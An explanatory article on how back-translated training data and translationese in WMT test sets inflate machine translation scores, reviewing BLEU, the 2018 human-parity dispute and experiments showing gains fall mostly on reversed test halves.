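# Translationese and inflated evaluation scores in systems trained on back-translated data

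## What are back-translation, translationese and a reversed test set?

Back-translation makes extra training data for machine translation systems. Developers take ordinary text in the language they want to translate into, have a machine translate it into the other language, and train on the resulting pairs. The method became standard because it raised scores on public tests, often by several points. *On The Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained With Back-Translation* (Edunov, Ott and colleagues, 2019) confirmed that, on the usual automatic measure, the gain appears almost entirely on test sentences whose source text is itself a translation. Researchers have since argued over whether the method helps with ordinary text, and whether the tests could detect any such benefit. A related question now applies to chat assistants, which developers train partly on text that language models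 wrote.

### Bitext and back-translation

A translation system is trained on bitext, which consists of pairs of sentences in two languages, where one sentence is a human translation of the other. The proceedings of the European Parliament are a well-known example. The system translates from the source language into the target language.

Bitext is scarce next to text in a single language. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, had 4.2 million English–German sentence pairs to train on, and 160 million German news sentences with no English counterpart. They tried two ways of using the German. One was to pair each German sentence with an empty source, which helped a little, but too much of this data made the network "unlearn" its dependence on the source sentence. The other was back-translation, which for an English-to-German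 system has three steps:

1. Train a model in the opposite direction, from German to English, on the bitext.
2. Use that model to translate a large body of German text into English.
3. Add the new pairs to the bitext and train the English-to-German system on the mixture.

Only the source side of each new pair is synthetic. The English is machine-translated and may be clumsy or wrong, but a journalist wrote the German, so the system learns to produce real German. Sennrich and colleagues back-translated 3.6 million sentences, which took about a week on one graphics card, and mixed them in without marking which pairs were synthetic. On the 2015 test set, their single English-to-German system went from 22.8 to 25.7 on BLEU, an automatic score from 0 to 100 defined below.

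Three years later the proportions had changed a good deal. The largest experiment in *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* (2018) used 226 million German sentences, against about 5 million pairs of bitext. An example from the paper shows how rough the synthetic side can be. The human English version of one German sentence reads "These competing principles of fairness underlie not only the political debate". The model's most probable translation was "These conflicting interpretations of fairness are not solely based on the political debate", which gets the relation backwards. When the model instead drew words at random according to their probabilities, it also put "Mr President" at the front, presumably picked up from parliamentary transcripts.

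The randomly drawn translations nevertheless made better training data. The system trained on bitext alone averaged 31.0 BLEU over five years of test sets. Adding 24 million synthetic pairs raised the average to 31.8 when the sources were the most probable translations and to 33.5 when they were random draws. *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* argues that the most probable translations are too regular, so a system learns less from them than from more varied input. Mistakes on the source side also do limited harm, since the system never has to learn to write them.

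Forward translation starts from text in the source language instead. An existing English-to-German system translates English sentences, and developers add the pairs of natural English and machine-made German to the bitext. Bogoychev and Sennrich (2019) point out in *Domain, Translationese and Noise in Synthetic Data for Neural Machine Translation* that errors are intuitively a bigger problem than in back-translation, because the new system learns to produce the machine-made German.

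### BLEU

Kishore Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU in 2002. It measures how many short word sequences a system's output shares with a reference, meaning a human text that serves as the standard of comparison. A sequence of n words is an n-gram. For each length from one word to four, the precision pₙ is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference, and no n-gram earns credit more often than the reference contains it. The score is the geometric mean of the four precisions, multiplied by a penalty for output that is too short:

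BLEU = 100 × BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The brevity penalty, BP, equals 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the length of the reference in words and c is the length of the output. Without this penalty, a system could score well by producing only the few words most likely to match the reference.

Suppose the reference is "the committee will publish its report on Friday morning" and the system writes "the committee will publish the report on Friday".

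| Length of sequence | Sequences in the output | Found in the reference | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 8 | 7 | 0.875 |
| 2 words | 7 | 5 | 0.714 |
| 3 words | 6 | 3 | 0.500 |
| 4 words | 5 | 1 | 0.200 |

The output has "the" twice and the reference has it once, so the second "the" doesn't count as a match. The product of the four precisions is 0.0625, and its fourth root is 0.5. The output has eight words and the reference has nine, so the brevity penalty is e^(−0.125), or about 0.88. Multiplying 0.5 by this penalty gives the sentence a score of about 44 out of 100.

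Now take "the committee's report will come out on Friday morning". It means nearly the same thing as the reference but shares no four-word sequence with it, so p₄ is zero and the whole score is zero. Evaluators reduce this problem by pooling the counts over the whole test set before dividing, so one such sentence has little effect. Even with pooling, a translation still gets a higher BLEU score for matching the wording one person happened to choose, which becomes a problem when that wording is itself a translation.

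### Translationese

Translated text differs, on average, from text first written in the same language. The features that set it apart are called translationese, a term that goes back to Martin Gellerstam's 1986 study of Swedish novels translated from English. Wintner (2016), in *Translationese*, stresses that the differences are statistical and do not indicate a poor translation, although the word is ordinarily used as an insult.

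Zhang and Toral (2019), in *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets*, sort the features of translationese under four headings. The translation scholar Mona Baker attributed three of them, simplification, explicitation and normalisation, to translation between any languages. The fourth, interference, which Gideon Toury described as a law of translation, depends on the particular source language.

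Simplification means that a translation uses plainer language than a native author would. A translator might write "walked" where a novelist working in English would write "trudged". In measurements on Spanish texts, translations had a less varied vocabulary and shorter sentences than originals, which fits this idea.

Explicitation is the habit of spelling out what the original left the reader to infer, often by adding a connecting word. Koppel and Ordan (2011), in *Translationese and Its Dialects*, counted such words in European Parliament speeches translated into English and in speeches first given in English. "Therefore" was nearly twice as frequent in the translations, and "moreover" was more than four times as frequent.

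Normalisation makes a translation conform more closely to the conventions of the target language. If a speaker breaks off and restarts a sentence, for example, the translation may have one complete, grammatical sentence. *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (Graham, Haddow and Koehn, 2019) lists a preference for conventional grammar and an avoidance of repetition among the traits that Baker and colleagues reported.

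Interference is the influence of the source language on the wording of a translation. "Of" is among the most over-represented words in English translated from French, which forms its possessives with *de*. "Me" makes up about 0.15% of the words in original English speeches, compared with 0.03% in translations from Finnish and 0.20% in translations from German.

Categories such as explicitation and simplification overlap in practice. Koppel and Ordan also found that translated speeches had fewer personal pronouns and more instances of "the", but they could not say whether this was explicitation ("the man" in place of "he") or simplification. *Translationese as a Rational Response to Translation Task Difficulty* (2026) notes that the field still lacks a unified account of what causes translationese, and proposes that it reflects the mental load of the translation task.

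Software can detect the pattern, whatever its cause. Koppel and Ordan had a classifier distinguish translated English from original English, a task on which random guessing would be right half the time. They gave it only the frequencies of 300 function words, such as "the", "of" and "therefore", so that it could not rely on a text's topic. They used 1,000 parliamentary passages translated from Finnish, French, German, Italian and Spanish, and 1,000 originally in English. They then repeated the experiment on newspaper articles, some written in English and others translated from Greek, Hebrew and Korean.

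| Classifier trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament | Parliament | 96.7% |
| Newspapers | Newspapers | 86.3% |
| Both together | Both together | 90.5% |
| Parliament | Newspapers | 64.8% |
| Newspapers | Parliament | 58.8% |

A second classifier had to name the source language of a translated parliamentary passage, and chose correctly among the five in 92.7% of cases.

The last two rows of the table show that a classifier that is nearly perfect on familiar material does only somewhat better than chance when both the genre and the source languages change. *Unsupervised Identification of Translationese* (Rabinovich and Wintner, 2016) confirmed in a variety of settings that accuracy falls outside the training domain. Interference explains part of the loss. When Koppel and Ordan trained on translations from one Romance language and tested on another, accuracy stayed between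 84.5% and 91.5%, but when either the training or the test translations came from Finnish, it was mostly near 60%. The passages were also long, at nearly 2,000 words each in the parliamentary material. A single sentence offers far less evidence, so these figures are not the odds of spotting one translated sentence.

Most bitext doesn't record which side was written first, which limits what anyone can find out about training data. *Translationese as a Language in “Multilingual” NMT* (2019), a paper on neural machine translation, had to use trained classifiers to guess which side of each pair was the original. For the best-known test sets, the organisers recorded the original language in the files.

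### How WMT built its test sets

WMT began as the Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation and is now a conference. Each year it runs a shared task in which research groups and companies translate fresh news sentences, and the organisers compare the systems by automatic scores and human judgement. Its test sets, named "newstest" followed by the year, became the field's common benchmark.

Up to 2013 the organisers took about 500 sentences from each of six languages and translated them into the other five, so that one test set served every language pair. For French to English, about two thirds of the sentences were therefore originally written in another language, such as Czech. Bojar, Buck and colleagues (2014) report in *Findings of the 2014 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* that people had questioned whether such sentences were a sensible test of French–English translation,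 and they cite Koppel and Ordan on translationese.

The 2014 design removed the third languages. For each language pair, the organisers had about 1,500 sentences of English news translated into the other language, and about 1,500 sentences of news in that language translated into English. The French, German, Czech and Russian sets each had 3,003 sentence pairs, and the Hindi set had 2,507. The organisers used the same pairs to test both directions, which Zhang and Toral point out halves the cost of making test sets. The design lasted through 2018, although the sizes varied. The 2017 Chinese–English set, for example, had 1,000 sentences first written in Chinese and 1,001 first written in English.

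For a system that translates English into German, such a test set looks like this:

| | Source given to the system | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Direct half | Natural: English as first written | Translated: a human translation into German |
| Reversed half | Translated: a human translation into English | Natural: German as first written |

The direct half consists of the sentences first written in the source language, and it resembles what most users want from a translation system. The reversed half consists of the sentences first written in the target language, so the system receives a translation and has to produce something like the original. The labels depend on the direction of translation, so if the same file is used to test German to English, the two halves swap names. Terms for the split vary. Edunov and colleagues use "direct" and "reverse", while Freitag, Caswell and Roy (2019),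 in *APE at Scale and its Implications on MT Evaluation Biases*, use source-language-original and target-language-original.

No pair in the table is natural on both sides, so an evaluator who wants natural input has to accept a translated reference. In 2019 the organisers told their translation agencies to translate "as literally as possible" while keeping each sentence fluent, and to avoid merging sentences. These instructions probably encourage interference, because they ask the translator to stay close to the structure of the original.

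The organisers dropped the reversed half of the test sets that same year. Barrault, Bojar and colleagues (2019) explain in *Findings of the 2019 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT19)* that translated sources could distort both automatic and human evaluation. Apart from the French–German and German–Czech sets, every 2019 test set had only natural text on the source side. Much of the evidence that established back-translation dates from before the change, when half of each score came from reversed sentences. Like back-translated training pairs, those sentences have a translated source and a natural target, but a person rather than a machine translated the source.

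## Do translated source sentences make translation systems look better than they are?

Human raters score nearly every machine translation system higher on the reversed half of a test set, where the source sentences are themselves translations, than on the direct half. This holds across the systems entered at WMT, regardless of their training data. The problem drew attention in 2018, when researchers disputed Microsoft's claim that its system translated Chinese news as well as people did.

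### The human-parity dispute

Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft reported in 2018 that their Chinese-to-English system had achieved "human parity" on news. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores human raters gave the system's output and those they gave human translations of the same text. This definition makes parity easier to claim with a weak test, because an evaluation with too few sentences will also fail to find a difference.

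The scores came from direct assessment, in which a rater gives each translation a number from 0 to 100. (The name is unrelated to the direct half.) Some raters are stricter than others, so evaluators usually standardise the scores by subtracting each rater's average and dividing by that rater's standard deviation. A standardised score of 0 is average for that rater, and 0.2 is a fifth of a standard deviation above that.

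Microsoft used WMT's 2017 Chinese–English test set, about half of which was English news that had been translated into Chinese. To compare its system with human translators, the company commissioned new English translations of all the Chinese text. For the half that began as English, both the people and the system were therefore translating a Chinese translation back into English.

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, suspected that the half of the test set first written in English favoured the machine, because translators tend to simplify and simpler Chinese should be easier to translate. They recruited two professional translators and three bilingual researchers to compare three English versions of each sentence: Microsoft's human translation, the output of Microsoft's system and the output of Google Translate. The raters saw 503 sentences in their original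 order, along with the neighbouring sentences, and ranked the versions from best to worst. TrueSkill, a statistical method, converted the rankings into scores. On sentences first written in Chinese, the human translation scored 1.94 and Microsoft's system 1.20, a significant difference. On sentences first written in English, the system scored 1.06 and the human translation 0.77, but the difference was not significant.

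Microsoft's own ratings showed the same pattern. After adjusting for sentence length and for variation among sentences and raters, Toral and colleagues estimated that Microsoft's system gained more than 6 points out of 100 on the reversed half and Google Translate more than 10. The human translation gained very little, though it should have benefited too if the reversed sentences had merely been easier for everyone.

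Graham and colleagues also split Microsoft's published ratings by half of the test set. The table gives standardised scores, and "Combo-5" and "Combo-6" are two versions of Microsoft's system.

| | Direct half | Reversed half | Both halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's human translation | 0.185 | 0.252 | 0.218 |
| Combo-5 | 0.048 | 0.393 | 0.218 |
| Combo-6 | 0.042 | 0.434 | 0.235 |
| English side of the WMT test set | −0.144 | −0.089 | −0.117 |

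The human translation led on the direct half, but Combo-6 led on the reversed half by enough to come out slightly ahead overall. On the reversed half (last row), the English side of the WMT set is the journalists' original news text, yet raters scored it half a standard deviation below the machine's output. Presumably the bilingual raters were judging it against the Chinese, so anything the translator into Chinese had dropped or altered counted against the original.

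These figures are based on very few sentences. Hassan and colleagues reported at least 1,827 ratings for each system, but Graham and colleagues found that the raters had scored the same sentences repeatedly. The direct half of the evaluation contained 92 distinct sentences and the reversed half 89, with about nine ratings for each sentence. The systems might have ranked in a different order on another 90 sentences.

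Graham and colleagues therefore calculated that a fair test needs roughly 385 sentences to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as small as the one between the human translation and Microsoft's best system. Läubli and colleagues, who had also challenged the parity claim in 2018, used 55 documents, which gives about a 19% chance. Graham and colleagues also criticize Toral and colleagues for using only five raters, whose agreement was low. On the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the two professionals scored 0.254 and the researchers 0.130.

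A new evaluation by Graham and colleagues used only the direct half, with around 900 sentences for each set of translations. Crowd workers rated the sentences in order, in the context of the full article. The human translation averaged 80.3 out of 100 and Combo-6 averaged 76.5, a statistically significant difference. When workers rated whole articles instead, the human translation averaged 78.9 and Combo-6 averaged 76.0. With only about 110 articles for each, that difference was not significant, so it would have counted as parity under Microsoft's definition.

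So the 2018 system had not matched human translators on natural Chinese news. It is harder to say how much of the original result came from the reversed half, because the new evaluation also gave raters more context and many more sentences. The best evidence is that, within each set of ratings, the human lead shrank or disappeared on the reversed half.

### Human scores at WMT

Zhang and Toral tested whether the Chinese–English result was specific to one test set. They recalculated the direct assessment scores from WMT's 2016 to 2018 news tasks separately for each half of the test sets. The tasks covered 17 translation directions, all to or from English. For every direction and year, they compared the score of the top-ranked system on each half with that of the top-ranked system on the whole set.

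The direct half always gave the lower score, but the size of the gap varied widely. In English to Turkish in 2017, the leading score was 53.4 on the whole set, 13.4 points lower on the direct half, and 11.8 points higher on the reversed half. In Russian to English in 2018, the leading score was 81.0, and the two halves differed by 0.1 points.

Graham and colleagues tracked individual systems in the 2017 and 2018 WMT tasks, rather than whichever came top. They subtracted each system's average score on the direct half from its average on the reversed half. The mean increase ranged from 1.65 points for Russian-to-English systems to 18.04 for English-to-Latvian systems. All but six of the 302 system entries scored higher on the reversed half. Differences between raters can't explain this, because WMT shuffled the sentences and gave each rater nearly equal shares of both halves.

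Another complication is that WMT's raters normally judged how well a translation expressed the meaning of the reference, without reading the source sentence. On the direct half, the reference is itself a translation. If the human translator took liberties, an accurate system could lose points for not taking the same ones. Some of the gap at WMT may therefore come from the target side, but probably not all of it, since Toral and colleagues found the same tendency with raters who could see the Chinese source.

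Zhang and Toral also examined why the gap is larger in some translation directions than in others. The similarity of the two languages made no significant difference, but the gap was smaller where the best system scored higher, with a correlation above 0.75 in absolute value. Part of that correlation comes from the calculation. They plotted the score on the direct half against the difference between that score and the score on the whole set, so a direction with an unusually low score on the direct half will tend to show a large gap as well. The pattern is still plausible, since easy source sentences make less difference to a strong system, and the largest gaps did occur in directions where systems were weak, such as English to Latvian.

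### BLEU scores on the two halves

Graham and colleagues expected BLEU scores, like human ratings, to be higher on the reversed half, but they found mixed results when they compared the halves for every system in the WMT news tasks from 2015 to 2018. The table gives the mean change from the direct half to the reversed half for the eight languages that WMT paired with English in both directions. The human scores are on a 100-point scale.

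| Language paired with English | Human, into English | Human, out of English | BLEU, into English | BLEU, out of English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | +3.56 | +8.43 | −2.52 | +0.02 |
| Czech | +5.21 | +12.67 | +1.13 | +0.56 |
| Estonian | +7.03 | +6.21 | +2.30 | +0.86 |
| Finnish | +4.48 | +9.47 | −0.06 | +3.07 |
| German | +7.73 | +6.53 | +10.03 | −6.34 |
| Latvian | +3.17 | +18.04 | −2.00 | +8.12 |
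| Russian | +1.65 | +13.28 | +0.90 | +3.09 |
| Turkish | +5.25 | +11.38 | +4.38 | +2.53 |

Sentence length could have caused the mixed results, because it differs between the halves and BLEU counts sequences of up to four words. Graham and colleagues repeated the comparison using only single-word matches, which should be less sensitive to length, and the results were still mixed. They concluded that BLEU scores on two different sets of sentences may not be comparable.

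### The objection that the halves contain different sentences

The same objection applies to the human scores. The direct and reversed halves come from different newspapers, often in different countries, and one half might be about harder subjects. Graham and colleagues acknowledge the problem but think the comparison is sound enough because the organisers picked the news articles at random. Random selection doesn't fully answer the objection, because random samples of Latvian and English news can still differ in subject and style.

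Toral and colleagues tried to show that the source text was simpler in the reversed half. They took samples of about 22,270 words from each half of the Chinese source and divided the number of distinct words by the total. The ratio was 13% higher for text first written in Chinese, which fits the idea that translators simplify. But the articles first written in Chinese also seem to have been much shorter, averaging 7.3 sentences in the part of the test set that the raters saw, compared with 25.5 for those first written in English. A sample drawn from many short articles covers more subjects than one drawn from a few long articles, and would probably have a more varied vocabulary even if neither had been translated.

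Reversing the direction of translation allows a better check, because the half of the test set that had original source sentences now has translated ones, and vice versa. If the articles first written in English were easier, systems would score higher on them in both directions. For German they did, by 6.34 BLEU points in one direction and 10.03 in the other. Much of the BLEU difference for German therefore seems to come from the articles themselves rather than from which side was translated.

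Human scores don't follow that pattern. For all eight languages, they are higher on the reversed half in both directions, so English articles scored higher than the other articles when translated into English and lower when translated out of it. A fixed difference in difficulty between the articles cannot produce that result.

Averaging the two directions for each language roughly cancels such a fixed difference. Human scores then rise by about 6 to 11 points for every language. BLEU rises for seven of the eight languages, by 0.8 to 3.5 points, and falls by about 1.3 points for Chinese. This correction is rough, because different systems competed in each direction and a BLEU point in German is not equivalent to one in English, but it suggests that the mixed BLEU results hide a modest advantage for translated sources.

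The check does not account for one difference in content. In both translation directions, the reversed half consists of news from the target language's own press, and a system trained on a lot of such news might translate stories on the same subjects better. Ruling this out requires an experiment that holds the content constant. Edunov and colleagues attempted one using text that people had translated twice.

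### Effects on rankings

If translated source sentences raised every system's score equally, the scores would be inflated but the ranking would stay the same. Comparisons between systems, including those that established back-translation, are misleading only if some systems gain more than others.

Zhang and Toral compared WMT's official rankings with the rankings on the direct half alone, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. For German to English in 2017, τ was only 0.345, but it rose to 0.939 when they treated systems in the same WMT cluster as tied. Systems in a cluster do not differ significantly, so most of the changes in rank were between systems with no significant difference in the first place. Both figures probably overstate the agreement a little, because the official rankings are based partly on the direct half.

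Some systems' ranks changed considerably when only one half of the test set was counted. In Chinese to English in 2018, the University of Maryland's entry was ninth on the whole set and first on the reversed half, while one of the anonymous online services fell from second to tenth, though all these positions were within the top cluster. In Russian to English in 2016, a rule-based system from the company PROMT rose from fifth to joint first on the direct half, where its score increased while most systems' scores fell.

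For each task, Graham and colleagues calculated the correlation between systems' scores on the direct half and on the reversed half.

| | Human scores, 2017–2018 | BLEU, 2015–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 28 | 48 |
| Tasks with a correlation above 0.9 | 24 | 28 |
| Lowest correlation | 0.703 | 0.106 |

Both of the lowest correlations come from the 2018 Turkish-to-English task, which had only six systems, so one or two unusual results could have lowered them a good deal. Overall, human raters ranked systems in much the same order on either half, whereas BLEU did so less reliably, with a correlation of 0.9 or lower in 20 of the 48 tasks. A researcher who relied on BLEU for the whole set could therefore have chosen a system other than the one that did best on natural text. Back-translation is a likely source of such disagreements because its BLEU gains are mostly on the reversed half.

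### Test sets since 2019

Graham and colleagues recommended leaving reversed sentences out of future test sets, and WMT had already made that change for nearly all of its 2019 sets. The rule was still in place in 2025, when Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues reported in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that the source texts for every language pair were first written in the source language.

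By then, natural text was also becoming too easy. For news, social media and speech, the organisers used a model that predicts from the source text alone how well systems will translate it, and kept the documents it predicted they would translate worst. They checked by hand that the selected texts were difficult and not just garbled. For English news they collected only opinion pieces, which tend to have a more complex style than plain reports.

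On these harder, natural sources, the human reference reached the top cluster in only six of the 15 language pairs that people evaluated. In the other nine, at least one system did significantly better than the translation the organisers had commissioned from an agency. The quality of the agencies' work varied, and in English to Icelandic the human translation beat the best system by 20 points. Still, systems had now outscored professional translations on source texts that were not themselves translations.

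Scores can be inflated even when the source sentences are not translations. WMT's 2025 automatic ranking combined model judges with metrics trained to imitate human ratings. It placed Shy-hunyuan-MT first in all but one language pair, but Kocmi and colleagues report that human raters placed it considerably lower.

WMT (2026) listed 23 translation directions for 2026, with no language pair included in both directions. Making half of a test set from reversed translations would no longer save money, because that half couldn't also be used to test the opposite direction. The organisers also planned to have people rate nearly all the systems, without first using automatic scores to eliminate the weaker ones.

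The references changed more than the sources did. Translators could start from machine output and correct it, and many language pairs were to have no human reference at all. In the instructions for a companion task on automatic scoring, WMT (2026) describes the available references as machine translations that people have edited or that software has selected and reviewed. *In the Blind* (2026) describes a method for building the software-selected kind for 3,277 documents in 16 language pairs. A metric that uses a reference built from machine output may give higher scores to systems that resemble the one that produced it, much as BLEU gives higher scores to translations that match one translator's wording. Some developers have stopped using references. For *North Small Translate* (2026), the language model GPT-5.6 Sol scored translations of the 2026 test set separately for accuracy and fluency.

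## On which test sentences do the BLEU gains from back-translation fall?

Most of the BLEU gain from back-translation comes from the reversed half of a test set, where the source is a translation and the reference is natural text. On the direct half, systems trained on millions of sentence pairs usually gain little or lose points, though at least one such system gained on both halves. When bitext is scarce, both halves gain, and the reversed half usually gains more. The gains also depend on how developers generate the back-translations.

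### Results in four translation directions

Edunov and colleagues trained one system on bitext alone and another on the same bitext plus back-translated data, for English-German and English-Russian in both directions. The English-to-German bitext had 5.18 million sentence pairs. Back-translation added 226 million German sentences, paired with English translations generated by random sampling, as in *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale*. The other three directions each had between 26 and 28 million pairs of bitext. Their back-translation systems were Facebook's entries to WMT in 2019, for which Facebook had 424 million English and 76 million Russian sentences available.

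Each half of the test had 500 news sentences, and professional translators made new translations of them all for the experiment.

| Direction | Direct half, bitext only | Direct half, with back-translation | Change | Reversed half, bitext only | Reversed half, with back-translation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 33.7 | 32.3 | −1.4 | 31.3 | 38.9 | +7.6 |
| German to English | 40.3 | 38.6 | −1.7 | 43.0 | 48.7 | +5.7 |
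| English to Russian | 31.3 | 31.9 | +0.6 | 40.5 | 50.6 | +10.1 |
| Russian to English | 43.8 | 41.2 | −2.6 | 31.8 | 40.3 | +8.5 |

The small changes on the direct half depend partly on who wrote the reference. When Edunov and colleagues scored the same outputs against WMT's own references, the English-to-German loss of 1.4 points became a gain of 1.2, and the other three changes were between −1.2 and +0.1. A change of about one point on 500 sentences is therefore weak evidence of either harm or benefit. The gains on the reversed half are several times larger.

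The same paper lists BLEU by half for 16 English-to-German systems from WMT's 2018 task. Fifteen of them scored lower on the reversed half than on the direct half, by as much as 16.8 points, partly because English news gets higher BLEU scores in this language pair. The exception was Facebook's entry, which used back-translation on a very large scale and scored 45.8 on the direct half and 46.1 on the reversed half. It ranked tenth on the direct half and first on the reversed half, four points ahead of the next best. On the whole set it ranked sixth by BLEU, although human raters put it first.

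This comparison is looser than the first, because the entrants differed in many ways besides their use of back-translation, which was already common. One other system, from LMU Munich, had almost no drop, at 0.9 points. It had learned to translate without any bitext, a technique that usually relies on back-translation too. But it scored only about 15 on each half, which left little room for a large difference.

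### How a gain on the whole set can hide a loss

Until 2019 most researchers reported one BLEU score for both halves together. Bogoychev and Sennrich show what such a score can conceal. They trained French-to-English systems on 35.8 million sentence pairs, then added 49.8 million English news sentences with back-translated French sources. A transformer, the standard type of network for translation, produced these sources by random draws. The results on the 2013 test set were:

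| | Bitext only | With back-translation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct half (French news) | 47.4 | 45.8 | −1.6 |
| Reversed half (English news) | 35.4 | 39.5 | +4.1 |
| Whole set | 41.6 | 42.9 | +1.3 |

The "whole set" here leaves out sentences first written in a third language.

Because BLEU pools its counts, the score for a whole set is not exactly the average of its parts, but it is often close. If w is the share of reversed text, d the change on the direct half and r the change on the reversed half, then:

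change on the whole set ≈ (1 − w) × d + w × r

With equal halves this gives 0.5 × (−1.6) + 0.5 × 4.1 = 1.25, close to the measured 1.3. The two parts would cancel at w = 1.6 / 5.7, or about 0.28. If the test set had contained 20% reversed text instead of about half, the same systems would have shown a small loss from back-translation rather than a gain. A developer who wanted to translate French news and trusted the whole-set score would have chosen the system with the lower BLEU on French news. Readers may not have found that system worse, though, because human raters did not agree with BLEU.

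The 2013 set is typical of the six test sets from 2008 to 2013. Across these sets, back-translation lowered the direct score by 1.4 to 3.3 points and raised the reversed score by 2.5 to 5.5. The whole-set score rose on all six, by 0.3 to 1.9 points, which concealed the drop in the direct score.

Bogoychev and Sennrich repeated the experiment with back-translations from an older kind of network, whose English-to-French output scored about 3 BLEU points lower. Scores on the direct half still fell in every year, but by less than before, and by only 0.1 points in 2008. Scores on the reversed half rose about as much as with the better translations. With this much bitext, better back-translations did not prevent the drop in score on natural text.

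### Forward translation

Forward translation, which pairs natural source text with a machine-translated target, tends to have the opposite effect. To test it, Bogoychev and Sennrich translated 46.1 million French news sentences into English with both kinds of network. The older network was slightly better in this direction. With its translations, BLEU on the direct half rose by 0.8 to 1.5 points in five of the six years and fell by 0.9 in the other. On the reversed half, BLEU fell in all six years, by 1.3 to 2.3 points.

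The transformer's translations also lowered the reversed score every year, but they raised the direct score in only two years out of six. The benefit to natural text therefore seems to depend on starting with a good enough system.

On the whole set, forward translation with the older network lost between 0.1 and 1.3 points every year. A researcher with only that number would have dropped forward translation and kept back-translation, even though the direct half favoured forward translation in BLEU. (Human raters again disagreed, and found its output the least fluent.)

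*On the Language Coverage Bias for Neural Machine Translation* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2021) tested back-translation and forward translation on WMT's 2020 test sets, in which every source sentence was natural text. The researchers started with 41.0 million English-German sentence pairs, 21.8 million English-Chinese and 13.0 million English-Japanese, and added an equal number of synthetic pairs made from English news. These pairs were back-translations when the system translated into English and forward translations when it translated out of English.

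| Language paired with English | Back-translation, into English | Forward translation, out of English |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | +0.5 | +1.9 |
| Japanese | +0.3 | +1.0 |
| German | −3.3 | +0.5 |

The columns cover opposite translation directions, so they don't compare the methods on the same task. Still, on natural sources, back-translation barely raised the Chinese and Japanese scores and considerably lowered the German score. These test sets have no reversed half, so they can't show whether the method had gains elsewhere.

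### Larger losses, and a case with gains on both halves

Marie, Rubino and Fujita (2020) report the largest losses on natural text in *Tagged Back-translation Revisited*. They had 5.2 million English–German and 32.8 million English–French sentence pairs, and back-translated 25 million news sentences for each direction. They generated the sources with beam search, which keeps the few most promising partial translations at each step and produces something close to the most probable sentence. Some of their systems used tags to mark synthetic data, but the figures here are for the systems without tags.

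They tested on nearly every WMT news set from 2008 to 2019 that covered these languages. On text first written in the source language, back-translation lowered BLEU in all 32 comparisons, by between 0.9 and 12.1 points. The largest loss was in English to French on the 2014 set, where the score on news first written in English fell from 38.2 to 26.1. The rest of that set gained 6.1 points, but this time the score on the whole set fell by 3.1.

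In their results, the remaining sentences gained between 1.9 and 10.4 points on test sets from 2014 onwards, but the change on older sets ranged from −1.7 to +2.5. Marie and colleagues suggest that the character of the translated text may vary from year to year. A simpler explanation is that they grouped together all sentences not first written in the source language, and in the older sets most of these came from a third language. A Czech sentence in the French–English set, for example, is a translation on both sides. Bogoychev and Sennrich removed such sentences from the same French–English sets and found gains of at least 2.5 points every year. The gain seems to require both a translated source and a reference that is natural text.

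Freitag and colleagues obtained a different result on the direct half. Their English-to-German system was trained on about 5 million sentence pairs and 216.5 million back-translated German sentences. They added noise to the synthetic English by deleting, blanking out or reordering some of the words. BLEU rose on both halves of all four test sets from 2014 to 2017. The average rose from 33.1 to 34.3 on the direct half, from 27.7 to 34.4 on the reversed half, and from 31.2 to 34.7 on the whole sets. Natural text benefited, but the reversed half gained more than five times as much.

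Three of these experiments are comparable because they all translated English into German, had about 5 million sentence pairs and used the 2014 test set. The first row comes from Marie and colleagues, the second from Edunov and colleagues and the third from Freitag and colleagues. All the direct-half scores use WMT's own references.

| Back-translations made by | German sentences added | Direct half | Reversed half | Difference between halves |
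|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 25 million | −3.3 | +2.7 | 6.0 |
| Random draws | 226 million | +1.2 | +7.6 | 6.4 |
| Added noise | 216.5 million | +1.9 | +7.2 | 5.3 |

The change in BLEU is five or six points higher on the reversed half each time. The results for both halves shift up or down together, which determines whether the direct half gains or loses. The comparison is rough because the second experiment used a sample of the test set with new source translations, and the beam-search system was a smaller network trained on far less German. The amount of German is unlikely to explain that system's losses, since BLEU fell further when Marie and colleagues increased their beam-search data to as many as 150 million sentences. Random draws and noise both make the synthetic sources less regular, which probably helped the other two systems.

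### When bitext is scarce

Marie and colleagues also simulated a language with few translated texts by keeping only 200,000 of their sentence pairs and back-translating 1 million sentences. In this setting, BLEU rose on natural text in every comparison, by 0.7 to 12.4 points. The table gives the changes on the 2014 test set for both amounts of bitext.

| Direction | Full bitext, direct half | Full bitext, reversed half | 200,000 pairs, direct half | 200,000 pairs, reversed half |
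|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | −2.5 | +7.0 | +8.4 | +13.3 |
| English to German | −3.3 | +2.7 | +3.3 | +6.1 |
| French to English | −4.7 | +5.6 | +4.5 | +10.5 |
| English to French | −12.1 | +6.1 | +4.5 | +10.3 |

A system trained on 200,000 pairs has had very little training data in the target language, so it can learn a lot from a million more sentences, even if their sources are poor. The reversed half still gained more than the direct half on every test set from 2014 onwards that had both. In German to English in 2018, the reversed half gained 21.1 BLEU points and the direct half gained 10.7.

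Differences in the proportion of synthetic data can't explain the losses with full bitext. The German experiments had about five synthetic pairs for each real one in both conditions, and the largest losses occurred with the full French bitext, where synthetic pairs were in the minority.

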